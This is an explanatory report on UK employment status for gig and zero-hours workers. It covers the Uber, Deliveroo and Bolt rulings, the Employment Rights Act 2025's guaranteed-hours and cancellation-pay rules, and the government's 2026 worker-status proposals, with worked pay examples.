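The business department, then called BEIS, took more than four years to answer the 2018 consultation on employment status. Its *Employment Status consultation Government Response* (2022) explains why ministers dropped the Good Work Plan's promise to make the status tests clearer in law. The consultation received 162 formal responses. The vast majority of respondents agreed that the system had problems, but they disagreed on a remedy, and most opposed writing the existing tests into an Act.

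Ministers gave three main reasons for not legislating on employment status. They said new legislation would create costs and uncertainty while businesses were recovering from the pandemic. They also said the Supreme Court had clarified the law in its 2021 judgment on Uber drivers, and companies needed time to adjust. Their third reason was that an Act might restrict judges' ability to rule against employers who design contracts to get round the law. The government also thought the three statuses gave Britain the right balance between flexibility and protection.

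The pandemic was a reason only for delay. The worry about restricting judges is more serious, and some respondents shared it, arguing that companies would find fixed tests easier to manipulate. But companies were already manipulating the tests that judges had developed. BEIS recorded that many respondents, chiefly unions but also some business bodies, were concerned about employers using substitution terms to exploit people, which Taylor wanted Parliament to prevent.

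Ministers published guidance instead of legislating, so the Taylor Review's piece-rate scheme did not become law. Part of the guidance explained which minutes count towards the minimum wage in platform work, such as time spent waiting for a customer after accepting a job. The current government reopened the question of employment status in October 2026.

### The Low Pay Commission's alternative

Taylor's proposal for a higher minimum wage on non-guaranteed hours went to the Low Pay Commission, whose *A Response to Government on 'One-sided Flexibility'* (2018) accepted his account of the problem. It cited a survey in which 7 per cent of employees, or 1.7 million people, were very anxious about unexpected changes to their hours. The Commission also found that the problem extended well beyond zero-hours contracts. For example, someone with seven guaranteed hours who regularly works 20 can lose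 the other 13 at any time.

But the Commission rejected the higher rate, which it called the premium. Employers said they would let staff swap shifts less often, because people could use swaps to get better-paid hours. A minority said they might use more self-employed people, and the Commission thought these were probably the employers it most needed to influence. Some unions feared that a company paying the premium would feel free to change hours at will. Others warned that a large premium could trap people in insecure jobs, since moving to a stable contract would mean a pay cut.

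The premium would also have treated people on similar pay differently. LITRG told the Commission that a 15 per cent premium would raise someone's pay from the 2018 minimum of £7.83 an hour to £9, while a colleague already earning £9 would get nothing extra for the same uncertainty.

Evidence from Australia was also discouraging. Employers there must pay casual staff 15 to 25 per cent more than permanent staff in the same job. But researchers who compared typical wages in ten occupations found an average gap of only 4 to 5 per cent, and a quarter of employees were still casual. Australia is an imperfect comparison because its supplement also makes up for the lack of paid leave and is not tied to the minimum wage. Still, the evidence suggests that a legal premium may not raise actual pay by the same amount.

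The Low Pay Commission recommended four measures instead:

- a right to switch to a contract that reflects the hours a person normally works
- a right to reasonable notice of shifts
- compensation for shifts that the employer cancels or cuts short without reasonable notice
- a written statement that tells people about these rights

The Low Pay Commission thought a right only to request better hours was too weak, since people who fear losing shifts are unlikely to ask. Ministers went ahead with it anyway. According to the Commission's *LPC publishes its recommendations to tackle one-sided flexibility* (2018), ministers said they would consider its views on that right while drafting the law, and consult on the other proposals. The UK government's *Good Work Plan* (2019) consultation on notice and cancellation pay ran from 19 July to 11 October 2019 and led to no legislation under the Conservatives.

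### The bill that never appeared, and the 2023 Act

Boris Johnson's government promised an employment bill in the Queen's Speech of December 2019, which could have put the rest of the Good Work Plan into law. The government did not introduce the bill, and it was not in the Queen's Speeches of 2021 or 2022. Some of the measures expected in it became law through bills from individual MPs, which the government supported.

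One of the Taylor Review's recommendations became the Workers (Predictable Terms and Conditions) Act 2023, which received Royal Assent that September. It would have let workers ask for a more predictable pattern of work, and let employers refuse on business grounds such as extra cost. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 election before bringing it into force, and Labour never did. The Employment Rights Act 2025 repeals it.

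### Guaranteed hours under the 2025 Act

The Employment Rights Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025. It contains measures that closely resemble the Low Pay Commission's first three, and it leaves much of the detail to regulations. The UK government consulted on that detail in *Ending one-sided flexibility* (2026), which ran from 2 June to 25 August 2026.

The Act requires employers to make an offer to every worker who qualifies, without waiting for a request, and the worker can turn it down. This goes further than the Commission's scheme, under which the worker would have had to exercise the right to switch and the employer could have refused for reasons listed in law.

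The Commission wanted the rights it proposed to apply whatever type of contract a person had, but the Act covers only people with no guaranteed hours or with guaranteed hours up to a limit called the hours threshold. For the right to guaranteed hours, the government prefers a threshold between 8 and 20 hours a week. With a threshold in that range, someone who has 22 guaranteed hours and regularly works 38 would have no right to an offer. The threshold for notice and cancellation pay may be different, and the government has not stated a preferred range for it.

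The Commission also predicted that some employers would use temporary contracts that ended before workers qualified. The Act allows a limited-term contract only where it is reasonable, for example to pick fruit. If an employer gives somebody several such contracts for similar work, a tribunal will presume them unreasonable unless the employer shows otherwise.

### One worker's hours

Suppose Carol washes pots in a hotel kitchen on a zero-hours contract for £14 an hour. In the 12 weeks after the law takes effect, she works 16, 20, 0, 18, 24, 8, 16, 22, 0, 20, 30 and 18 hours, a total of 192. These 12 weeks are her initial reference period, over which the hotel has to count her hours.

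At the end of that period, the hotel must offer her a contract that reflects her hours if she has worked regularly enough. Her mean is 16 hours a week. Her median, the middle value when the weeks are ranked by hours, is 18, because her two empty weeks lower the mean but barely affect the median. The median can also give little weight to busy weeks. In a UK government example, a worker does 8 hours a week for seven weeks and then 20 a week for five, which gives a mean of 13 but a median of only 8.

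Carol could accept the offer or keep her present contract. If she accepts, she may lose other rights. For example, if the government set the hours threshold for notice and cancellation pay at 16, she would keep those rights with 16 guaranteed hours a week but lose them with 18. The government argues that people with more guaranteed hours have less need of these rights, although a guarantee of 18 hours a week would not fix which days Carol worked.

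The government may also let employers adjust the offer slightly to fit their shifts. With a fixed margin of two hours, a hotel that uses eight-hour shifts could cut Carol's 18 hours to 16, which is exactly two shifts. With a 10 per cent margin, it could offer no fewer than 16.2 hours.

The right to reasonable notice applies from the moment the hotel plans a shift. Regulations will set a notice period that tribunals presume to be reasonable. The hotel has to justify giving Carol less, and she has to show why anything more was still too little. She could claim only for the loss that the late notice caused her. If the hotel cancels, moves or shortens a shift at short notice, it owes her cancellation pay, which is a share of what she would have earned. It owes nothing if she swaps the shift with a colleague or fails to turn up.

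The next table shows how much the remaining decisions could matter to her.

| Open choice | Main options | Effect on Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reference period | 12 weeks (preferred), 26 or 52 | First offer after three months, six months or a year |
| Weeks she must have worked out of 12 | 6, 8, 10 or 12 | She worked 10, so only the strictest option excludes her |
| Extra test of total hours | None, or a minimum such as 48, 72 or 96 | She passes with 192 |
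| Method of averaging | Mean or median | 16 or 18 hours |
| Notice presumed reasonable | 1, 2, 3 or 4 weeks | A rota issued ten days ahead meets only the first |
| Window for cancellation pay | 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7 days | If the hotel cancels four days ahead, she gets paid only under the last two |
| Amount of cancellation pay | 10 to 80 per cent, of actual pay or of the minimum wage | Between £10.17 and £89.60 for an eight-hour shift |

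The test of total hours matters more to people who already have some guaranteed hours, because they would need to work a set number on top. The UK government miscalculates the total in its example of someone with 24 contracted hours a week who must work 96 extra hours. It concludes that they must work 120 hours over the 12 weeks, which includes only one week's contracted hours. Twelve weeks at 24 hours is 288, so the person would have to work 384 hours. Employers who relied on the example would set the threshold far too low.

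Agency workers have the same three rights, but the duties fall on different businesses. The hirer, meaning the company where they work, must offer guaranteed hours. The agency must pay for cancelled shifts, though it can often recover the cost from the hirer. Each hirer counts only the hours worked for it, so if Joe, the agency worker in the Work Foundation's diary study, spread his hours over several venues, he might not work regularly enough at any of them to receive an offer. He would have a better chance of compensation for cancelled shifts.

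Genuinely self-employed people get none of these rights, so the guarantee of hours covers a delivery rider only if the rider is legally a worker.

### The hours threshold and the cost

The threshold determines how many people the Act reaches. The UK government cites research by the Living Wage Foundation, a charity that campaigns on pay, which found that 68 per cent of people with 1 to 8 guaranteed hours work beyond their contracted hours, compared with 49 per cent of those with 9 to 15 and 19 per cent of those with 16 to 24. These figures support a low threshold, but McCurdy finds that people working around 25 hours a week are as likely as those on fewer hours to feel very anxious about unexpected changes to their shifts, and warns that a threshold of eight hours could exclude three-quarters of people on variable-hours contracts.

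The two sets of figures measure different harms. A threshold of 16 or 20 hours would catch most of the mismatch between contracts and the hours people work, but it would miss many of the people whose employers rearrange their weeks without warning. A very low threshold is also easy to avoid, because an employer could escape an eight-hour threshold by guaranteeing nine. McCurdy would like the threshold to reach about 25 hours eventually, but recommends starting lower while the labour market is weak and then raising it, as governments did with the minimum wage.

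The government estimates that the zero-hours reforms could cost employers between £350 million and £2.9 billion a year, depending on the options ministers choose (Lutrario, 2026, *Zero-hours contract reforms could cost employers up to £2.9bn a year*). In a CIPD survey reported in Business Quarter's *Zero-hours reforms raise employer cost concerns* (2026), 65 per cent of employers that use zero-hours contracts expected higher personnel and management costs, and 31 per cent expected to make redundancies. These employers made their predictions before the rules were finished, and they had an interest in softer ones. The prediction that a third would rely more on temporary workers and contractors deserves more attention, because self-employed contractors would fall outside the Act.

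Ministers have not yet made these choices. Dearden (2026), in *Reform of Zero-hours and Similar Contracts*, promised that the government would respond after the consultation closed and then make regulations. On 28 August, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade told employers in its *Zero hours contracts* (2026) guidance that the new law was not in force. On 4 December, the Work Foundation wrote that key decisions on detail and timing had yet to be made. It had expected the rights to start in 2027, but the government's latest timetable gives no date.

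### From a single enforcement body to the Fair Work Agency

The Taylor Review recommended that the tax authority enforce holiday pay as well as the minimum wage. In the Good Work Plan, ministers went further and promised proposals for a single body to enforce employment rights. They consulted on the body in 2019 and confirmed in June 2021 that they would create it, but did not legislate. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provided for such a body, the Fair Work Agency.

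The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in March that the Agency would open on 7 April, with Matthew Taylor as its first chair, but would not use its enforcement powers until later. By June the UK government was describing the Agency as already in operation. It had taken over existing work on the minimum wage, employment agencies, gangmaster licensing and serious labour exploitation. The accounts probably differ because the Agency inherited these functions before it received its new powers, which will include ordering employers to pay missing holiday pay.

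The government proposes that the Agency should enforce cancellation pay, since an unpaid sum is easy to identify. It would leave guaranteed hours and notice to employment tribunals, which can judge what is reasonable. This would weaken the Act's main improvement on a right to request, which is that Carol would not have to ask for guaranteed hours. If the hotel never offered them, she would have to take it to a tribunal while still depending on it for shifts.

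The government proposes a penalty for employers who fail to pay cancellation pay. It would be half the amount owed, with a minimum of £100 per case and a maximum of £5,000 per worker, and would halve if the employer paid everything within 14 days. If the rate of cancellation pay were 30 per cent and the hotel withheld it from 50 staff on Carol's wage after cancelling an eight-hour shift, it would owe them £1,680. Paying within 14 days would reduce the penalty from £840 to £420. Under the present minimum wage rules, which set the penalty at 200 per cent of the amount owed, the reduced penalty would be £1,680.

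The UK government says the lower rate would give employers time to get used to a new duty. Minimum wage penalties also started at 50 per cent, and ministers raised them to 100 per cent in 2014 and 200 per cent in 2016.

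## How have the courts decided who is a worker when an app gives the orders?

Ministers decided in 2022 not to rewrite the law on employment status, so tribunals and courts still apply a definition from 1996 to people who get their work through an app. The Supreme Court has decided two such cases, ruling for Uber drivers in 2021 and against a union of Deliveroo riders in 2023. Platforms and drivers have since argued about which judgment applies to them.

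### The legal test

Section 230(3) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 gives worker status to employees and also, through limb (b), to some people who are not employees. The judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021) split limb (b) into three requirements:

- working for the other party: the contract commits the individual to perform work or services for that party
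- personal service: the individual undertakes to do the work themselves
- no customer relationship: the other party is not a client or customer of a profession or business that the individual runs

A claimant must meet all three. The word "control" does not appear in the definition, although most arguments about apps concern it. Judges look at control because it helps show whether someone is subordinate to a company or in business independently.

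Minimum wage and working time law use almost the same definition of a worker. Whether someone meets it is mostly a question of fact, so an appeal court will overturn the first tribunal's decision only if that tribunal misunderstood the law or reached a conclusion no reasonable tribunal could have reached.

### Why the judges looked past Uber's contracts

An employment tribunal heard the Uber case in 2016, when about 40,000 people in the UK drove for the company. The test claimants, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, wanted the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber lost at the tribunal and in three later appeals.

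Uber argued from its written terms that every ride was a contract between a driver and a passenger, and that Uber only supplied technology and collected the money. Drivers had to accept an agreement with Uber BV, the Dutch company that owned the app. Passengers accepted separate terms under which a subsidiary, Uber London, took bookings as the drivers' agent. After each trip, the app produced an invoice from the driver to the passenger, but the passenger never received it.

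Lord Leggatt, writing for all six judges, thought this account failed under ordinary contract law. Only Uber London held the licence needed to accept private hire bookings in the capital, and it had no written contract with the drivers. A company cannot make itself someone's agent through terms the person has never seen. Uber London must therefore have accepted the bookings itself and needed drivers to carry them out.

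He could have stopped there, but he thought the wider question was too important to leave open. Uber argued that a court should start with the written contract, but in *Autoclenz* (2011) the Supreme Court had let a tribunal disregard contracts that called car cleaners subcontractors. Uber said that judges could do this only where the written terms contradicted what people did in practice, and that its own terms did not. Lord Justice Underhill had accepted this argument when he dissented in the Court of Appeal in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2018).

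Lord Leggatt replied that Parliament created the rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday, so they do not depend on what the parties agree. The court therefore had to interpret the statute, which was meant to protect people who depend on a company and have little power to bargain with it. If judges began with the contract, a company that wrote all the terms could decide whether the law applied to it.

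The legislation also voids any term that excludes its protection, and Lord Leggatt extended this to terms that do so indirectly. A clause stating that Uber did not control its drivers was as ineffective as one stating that they were not workers. Written terms can still be evidence of what the parties agreed.

In *After Uber*, the labour lawyers Atkinson and Dhorajiwala (2021) focused on this "purposive approach" and its effect on written contracts. They cited the scholar Valerio De Stefano, who saw the ruling as part of a wider trend of courts rejecting platforms' arguments that employment law does not cover their workers.

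### The control that Uber's software exercised

Lord Leggatt found that Uber controlled drivers closely while they were working, even though they could choose when and where to work and could work for its competitors. He emphasised five features of the arrangement. Uber exercised much of its control through software.

| Feature | What happened | Role of software |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Uber set the fare and its own 20 per cent fee; drivers could charge less but not more | The app calculated each fare from time, distance and demand; staff decided on refunds |
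| Contract terms | Drivers had to accept Uber's standard terms | Slight; Uber's lawyers wrote the terms and drivers accepted them electronically |
| Accepting trips | Drivers learned the destination only at pick-up, and refusing too many trips brought warnings and a ten-minute lock-out | The app withheld the destination, tracked refusals and logged drivers off |
| Doing the work | Uber vetted cars, directed routes and removed drivers whose ratings stayed too low | The app gave directions and collected ratings; staff checked documents and handled complaints |
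| Contact with passengers | Uber stopped drivers from building up their own customers | The app assigned the nearest driver and hid phone numbers; a written rule banned later contact |

A driver had ten seconds to accept a trip. If the driver's acceptance rate fell below a set level (80 per cent, according to evidence at the tribunal), the app sent increasingly serious warnings. Eventually, a driver who declined three trips in a row was locked out of the app for ten minutes. Uber called this a "penalty" in an internal document, and Lord Leggatt compared it to docking an employee's pay. He agreed with Uber that refusals delayed passengers, but a rule that makes commercial sense can still put drivers in a subordinate position.

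Uber also used passengers' ratings to decide which drivers to warn and which to remove. On most websites, ratings help customers choose between sellers, but Uber's passengers could not choose their driver. Drivers with at least 200 trips and an average below 4.4 out of 5 received "quality interventions", and Uber deactivated their accounts if they did not improve. Lord Leggatt called this use of ratings "a classic form of subordination".

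He compared Uber with websites that take hotel bookings. Like Uber, these sites charge a fee, process payments and handle complaints, but the hotels set their own prices, offer different rooms and can deal directly with guests. A hotel can earn more by improving its rooms or changing its prices, whereas an Uber driver could earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's targets.

Later that year, the Amsterdam District Court went further. It held that Uber drivers were employees and described management by algorithm as a "modern relationship of authority" (Toh, 2021). Uber appealed. The British drivers had claimed only worker status, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether they were employees.

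### Which hours count

The Supreme Court also had to decide when drivers were working. Uber argued that they worked only while carrying passengers, or at most from the moment they accepted a trip. The tribunal had counted as working time all the time when a driver had the app on, was in the licensed area and was ready and willing to accept trips.

The Supreme Court upheld the tribunal's approach. A worker can turn down individual jobs and still have a contract with a company, provided they are obliged to do some work. The lock-out helped to prove that drivers had this obligation. Uber said the lock-out only affected drivers who had left the app on by accident, but this did not explain why drivers then had to wait ten minutes to log back in. Uber's welcome pack also described logging in as "going on duty".

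Suppose a driver logs on for ten hours, spending five with passengers, two driving to collect them and three waiting. At the current minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, the driver would be guaranteed £63.55 under Uber's main argument, £88.97 under its fallback argument and £127.10 under the tribunal's approach.

The judges did not settle whether waiting time counts as working time when a driver is logged in to several apps, known as multi-apping. Lord Leggatt thought this depended on the facts. If Uber was so dominant that drivers could not in practice offer their services to anyone else, they were at its disposal while they waited, but the answer might be different if they could work for a competitor. The tribunal had no evidence that a rival app was operating in London in 2016, so the drivers won on this point too.

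Uber responded that the judgment covered a small group of people who had used its app in 2016, and that it had since changed its business. In *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, the law firm Stevens & Bolton reports Uber's claim that drivers could now see the price and destination of a trip. In 2024, a critic quoted by Computer Weekly alleged that neither Uber nor Bolt, a rival ride-hailing company, had fully followed the ruling on waiting time, and that this left 40 to 60 per cent of true working time unpaid.

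### Why the Deliveroo riders lost

The Deliveroo case concerned collective bargaining. In November 2016, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) asked Deliveroo to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays for riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. Deliveroo refused, and the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise a union. The committee's *Decision on whether to accept the application* (2017) records that 41 of the 214 riders registered in the area belonged to the union. But the committee could act only if the riders were workers under trade union law, whose definition also requires personal service.

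Deliveroo gave the riders a new contract on 11 May 2017, twelve days before the committee's hearing began. The old contract had involved much more control, including strict rules on uniform. Under the new one, riders could work for competitors, wear what they liked and send a substitute without asking. Both sides agreed that the committee should judge the new contract.

The UK Supreme Court's *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023) sets out the committee's findings. The table compares them with the findings on Uber.

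| | Uber drivers, 2016 | Deliveroo riders, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Set by Uber | Set by Deliveroo, normally £3.75 a delivery |
| Time to accept an offer | Ten seconds | Three minutes |
| Destination | Shown at pick-up | Shown on collecting the food |
| Route | Suggested, but drivers risked losing money if they left it | Suggested, with no duty to follow it |
| Refusing jobs | Warnings, then a lock-out | No penalty |
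| Poor performance | Removal for low ratings | Possible termination for persistently slow deliveries |
| Working for competitors | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sending somebody else | Not in issue; both sides accepted that drivers worked personally | Allowed before or after accepting a job |

Deliveroo controlled its riders less than Uber controlled its drivers, mainly because it did not punish them for refusing work. It still set the fee, withheld the destination and monitored delivery times. The committee did not weigh these controls in detail, because it had decided that the riders' right to send a substitute was genuine. This meant they had not undertaken to do the work personally, so their claim failed however much the app controlled them. In the Uber case, nobody disputed that the drivers had to do the work personally, so they did not face this obstacle.

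The IWGB sought judicial review. The High Court refused to let it challenge the committee's reading of British law, and allowed it to argue only that Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protected the riders' right to bargain through a union. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this right requires an employment relationship, and that the riders did not have one. The judges considered how the arrangement worked in practice, including the fact that Deliveroo let riders refuse jobs and work for competitors. They described the right to appoint a substitute as "totally inconsistent" with an obligation of personal service.

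The judgment affects unions beyond Deliveroo. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, even people in an employment relationship have no right to compulsory collective bargaining under Article 11, although a country may choose to create one. *A blow*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the outcome as possibly fatal to the union's campaign for recognition at Deliveroo.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Deliveroo riders are limb (b) workers entitled to the minimum wage. The committee had said in passing that they were not, and the High Court's refusal kept that question out of the later appeals. The union's barrister accepted that he could not use the Uber judgment to reopen it.

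### How a substitution clause works

A substitution clause can defeat a claim to worker status because that status depends on whether people have undertaken to do the work personally. A rider who has personally delivered every meal for three years may still have had the right to send someone else. The tribunal has to decide whether that right is real and how far it extends.

In *Autoclenz*, the car cleaners' contracts had a substitution clause, but everyone understood that they had to do the work themselves, so the tribunal could disregard the clause. An earlier judge had warned that "armies of lawyers" would insert such clauses as a matter of form. He added that a realistic right to send a substitute still counts even if nobody has used it.

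Limits on the choice of substitute also matter. In the 2018 *Pimlico Plumbers* case, the plumber could pass jobs only to other people already working for the firm under similar obligations. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that he was a worker, because the main feature of his contract was still that he would do the work personally. Deliveroo let its riders choose almost anyone, except people whose own contracts it had ended for serious breaches or who had committed such breaches as substitutes.

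Few Deliveroo riders used this freedom, and the committee was puzzled about why they would need a substitute when they could log off or refuse jobs. Profit was one reason. A rider told the committee that he regularly used a substitute and kept 15 to 20 per cent of the fee. At £3.75 a delivery, he would have kept between 56p and 75p, leaving the substitute about £3 to £3.19. Deliveroo did not know who the substitutes were, and the rider was responsible for paying them.

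Atkinson and Dhorajiwala (2019) explain in *IWGB v RooFoods* that the union wanted the courts to read the requirement of personal service broadly enough to include the riders. One version of its test would have covered the services that a rider in fact carried out personally, which would have protected riders who never send anyone else in their place. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Underhill objected that a legal status should depend on people's genuine rights and obligations, because any other test would be too uncertain.

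He had a point about certainty, since a rider's status might otherwise change the first time a friend took a shift. But under the present rule, a right that benefits a handful of riders can remove protection from all of them. The rule also gives a company a reason to offer that right, which costs it little, if it does not mind strangers making its deliveries.

There is also some tension between the two Supreme Court cases. Lord Leggatt said that a contract term is void if its object is to exclude employment rights, and gave the substitution clause in *Autoclenz* as an example. But the committee had apparently accepted that Deliveroo could introduce its new terms even if it did so to defeat the union's claim. A platform can answer that it changed the real arrangement, not just the label, and that Parliament did not forbid companies to reorganise their work. The riders could not test this point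 in the Supreme Court. The government's October 2026 proposals would give substitution less weight, and Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny* reported that they could encourage group claims against platforms.

### Rulings from 2024 to 2026

In the largest of the recent cases, an employment tribunal found on 8 November 2024 that Bolt's drivers were workers. *Bolt drivers win ruling that they are workers in legal claim* (2024), by the drivers' solicitors, Leigh Day, puts the number of claimants at 15,000 and estimates that their compensation could exceed £200 million. Lewis Silkin's *Bolt drivers are workers says employment tribunal* (2024) puts the number at around 10,000.

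Bolt could not easily repeat Uber's defence because, under one of its business models, it admitted that it ran a transport business. It denied, however, that drivers had to work for it personally, pointing to Bolt Link, a scheme that lets a driver have other drivers work under the same account. Northridge Law's *Case update* reports that the tribunal found the scheme gave drivers no right of substitution and thought Bolt had probably devised it to protect itself against claims for worker status. The tribunal also called the supposed contract between driver and passenger "a fiction designed by Bolt", according to HR Magazine's *Bolt drivers win worker classification at tribunal*.

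The Employment Tribunal took a narrower approach to waiting time in *Bandi and others v Bolt* (2024), finding that a driver was working when logged in, in the licensed area, ready to accept trips and not multi-apping (using several ride-hailing apps at once). The claimants had not asked for a finding on multi-apping. After the ruling, Bolt pointed out that the findings did not cover multi-apping drivers, according to BBC News' *Bolt drivers win right to holiday and minimum wage*.

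Both sides appealed. Bolt argued that its drivers could pass rides to other drivers (Osborne-Crowley, 2026, *Bolt Says Driver Flexibility Sinks 'Worker' Status Criteria*). According to the trade magazine Employee Benefits, the company also objected to how the tribunal treated multi-apping, drivers' freedom to reject trips and job-by-job work. On 25 February 2026, the Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed Bolt's challenge to proceed (Osborne-Crowley, 2026, *Bolt Wins Bid To Challenge Drivers' Worker Classification*). Regardless of the appeal, the 2024 decision does not bind other tribunals.

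In October 2024, the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that drivers using Gett, an app for black cabs, were self-employed. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, explains that the drivers already had their own trade and used the app as one more source of customers. Gett did not penalise them for refusing rides, they followed Transport for London's rules on fares, and they could talk freely to passengers, so most of the features that counted against Uber were missing.

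Two companies that relied on drivers before the platforms arrived have had less success. Leigh Day's *Employment Appeal Tribunal upholds decision that Addison Lee must pay six-figure deposit* (2024) reports that Addison Lee, a London private hire and courier firm facing claims from over 600 drivers, failed in July 2024 to overturn an order to pay £125,000 in deposits if it wished to continue with parts of its defence. Tribunals make such orders when they think an argument has little prospect of success. A year later, the Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected British Car Auctions' challenge to a 2023 ruling that its drivers were workers, according to Leigh Day's *BCA drivers one step closer to compensation* (2025).

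### Control through incentives and information

Instead of giving orders as a human supervisor does, an app may only change what a person earns or knows. British judges have recognised some of this as control. In the Uber case, they counted it against the company that it hid passengers' destinations from drivers until pickup and used ratings, even though neither involved an order.

The law deals less well with incentives when judges decide whether someone waiting for work has a contract. The Employment Tribunal's *Bandi and others v Bolt press summary* (2024) describes two sample claimants who had learned that Bolt was not operating, or had stopped operating, a minimum acceptance rate. The tribunal held that they had no worker contract until they accepted a trip. Other claimants had one earlier, partly because of the threat of being blocked from the app.

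Suppose one app locks drivers out for ten minutes after they refuse three trips in a row. A driver who usually earns £15 an hour loses £2.50. Another app has no lock-out, but pays a £2.50 bonus to anyone who accepts three trips in a row. Refusing costs £2.50 either way. The lock-out is evidence of an obligation to accept work, while a tribunal might see the bonus as a reward for something the driver was free not to do. A platform could therefore replace lock-outs with bonuses and keep much of its influence over drivers while weakening their claim to be paid for waiting.

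In the Deliveroo case, the union alleged that the company had offered surge pricing, which raises fees at busy times, at the exact time of a union meeting on 8 November 2016 to draw riders away. The Central Arbitration Committee made no finding on whether this was true, because it could decide whether the riders were workers without one. If it was true, Deliveroo could have used fees to influence when riders worked without giving them any instruction to do so.

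Platforms can fairly reply that independent businesses respond to incentives too. A builder who gets a bonus for finishing early does not become the customer's worker. Lord Leggatt's comparison with hotels suggests a better test, which is whether people can set their own prices, win their own customers and profit from doing the work well. The builder can quote more for the next job and a black-cab driver can pick up a passenger in the street, but an Uber driver in 2016 could not turn a satisfied passenger into a regular customer.

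This approach still depends on facts that a company can change faster than a court can rule on them. The Supreme Court's 2021 judgment described the Uber app of 2016. A platform can use a software update to show drivers the destination or replace a penalty with a bonus, then argue that an earlier ruling no longer applies. Drivers then have to start again with evidence about the new version.

The platform holds much of that evidence. Its software records every offer, refusal and rating, which should make control easier to prove than when supervisors gave instructions by word of mouth. But the Uber drivers' case also relied on the company's warning messages, its welcome pack and an internal document that described the lock-out as a penalty. If a platform words its documents more carefully, drivers depend more on the data, and they have had to bring separate court cases to get access to it.

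## What would the government's 2026 proposals on employment status change?

The government's proposals, published on 14 October 2026, would put more of the burden of proof on platforms. If a driver claimed holiday pay, the platform would have to show that the driver was not a worker. A courier under close control could also be a worker despite having a genuine right to send a substitute. The Deliveroo riders lost their case because they had such a right. The proposals leave out Labour's original promise to merge workers and employees into a single status.

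### From a single status to targeted reforms

The pledge goes back at least to Labour's 2021 Green Paper, as Lewis Silkin notes. In it, Labour wrote that "millions more working people will benefit from existing rights and protections" (quoted by the law firm Littler). In office, ministers left employment status out of the Employment Rights Bill. They explained in June 2025 that the subject was complex and would take longer than the bill, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2025* (2025), a guide for international lawyers.

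Labour's first year in government ended a month later with no consultation. In December, Andy McDonald, who had helped write the party's employment policy in opposition, told the New Statesman (2025) that each delay harmed people stuck in bogus self-employment. In January 2026, according to Westminster Brief, employment rights minister Kate Dearden promised MPs that the consultation would come "as soon as possible"; it came nine months later.

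By then ministers had narrowed the problem. In the April debate on single status, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Single Status of Worker Debate* (2026), the minister described people who work every day for low pay, under close control, while companies treat them as self-employed. To help them, Parliament needs to move the line between workers and the self-employed, but the single status would instead remove the line between workers and employees.

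Merging worker and employee status would affect many more employers. All current limb (b) workers would gain employees' rights, including redundancy pay, maternity leave and protection from unfair dismissal. CIPD's *Timetable of employment law changes UK* reports that employers use worker status widely, so it calls for careful consultation. Littler adds that worker status arguably gives flexibility to both sides. Ministers can act against a parcel company that mislabels its couriers without merging the two statuses, but postponing the merger also postpones the main protection against deactivation, a claim for unfair dismissal.

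### The new test for worker status

The government would change the personal service requirement, one of the three requirements for limb (b) status. Osborne Clarke explains that a tribunal would ask whether the person provides the services personally "and/or" is under "a significant level of direction or control".

Read literally, "and/or" means that either control or personal service is enough. A courier with a substitution clause could meet the requirement through control. An unsupervised freelance illustrator would meet it by doing the drawings herself. Tribunals would therefore rely heavily on the rule that excludes people dealing with a client or customer. Osborne Clarke expects that people who genuinely run a business, with the company as their client, could remain self-employed.

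For platforms, disputes would centre on the meaning of "significant". Uber's 2016 app would almost certainly meet that standard. Deliveroo's 2017 arrangements are a harder case, because the company kept some controls but did not punish riders for refusing work. Under the new test, a tribunal would have to weigh those facts against each other, which the Central Arbitration Committee never had to do.

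A tribunal would also have to decide whether bonuses and surge fees count as direction or control. If they do not, a company that now relies on a substitution clause could protect itself by redesigning its app instead.

The government has also made substitution less convenient for platforms by extending right-to-work checks, which test whether someone may legally work in Britain. DLA Piper's *Right to work compliance expands beyond employees* explains that, from October 2026, companies may have to check gig workers and their substitutes or face civil penalties. In 2017, Deliveroo did not know who its riders' substitutes were, and a platform in that position would now be taking a legal risk. The checks do not change anyone's employment status.

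### The presumption and its limits

The presumption would reverse the present burden of proof on worker status, but claimants would still have to prove the breach, for example that the company had underpaid their holiday pay. It would not cover employee status, so someone seeking redundancy pay would still have to show a contract of employment. The presumption would apply only in tribunal proceedings, so it would not directly help a courier who never brings a claim.

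Presumptions make the most difference when one side holds the evidence, as platforms do. If a platform failed to produce its log of offers and refusals, the driver would benefit from its absence under the proposals. The presumption would do little where the facts are clear and favour the company. The Deliveroo riders, for example, would also have needed the new test to win their claim.

### A courier and a designer

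Suppose Marek delivers parcels in his own van five days a week for one company, which pays him 70p a parcel. The company's app sets the order of his deliveries, gives him a time window for each and offers fewer routes to couriers who run late. His contract lets him send any licensed and insured driver in his place. The company honours that term, and a friend has covered for him twice.

Under the present test, Marek's claim fails on personal service because he has a real and almost unlimited right to send a substitute, so the tribunal would not need to decide how closely the app controls him. Under the proposed test, that control could satisfy the requirement. The company would then have to prove that it was Marek's customer, which would be difficult because he has no other clients and cannot set a price.

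If Marek delivers 120 parcels in a nine-hour day, he earns £84, or £9.33 an hour before he pays for the van. If he were entitled to the minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, he would earn at least £114.39, so the company would owe him another £30.39 a day, assuming that all nine hours count. He would also be entitled to 28 days of paid holiday, worth £3,203. Over a year of 232 working days, the extra wages and holiday pay would come to about £10,250. He could also qualify for guaranteed hours and cancellation pay once those parts of the Employment Rights Act 2025 take effect.

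If the company closed his account for slow deliveries, he still could not bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. His tax would not change either, because the consultation covers only employment rights. He would probably keep filing a self-employed tax return while receiving holiday pay.

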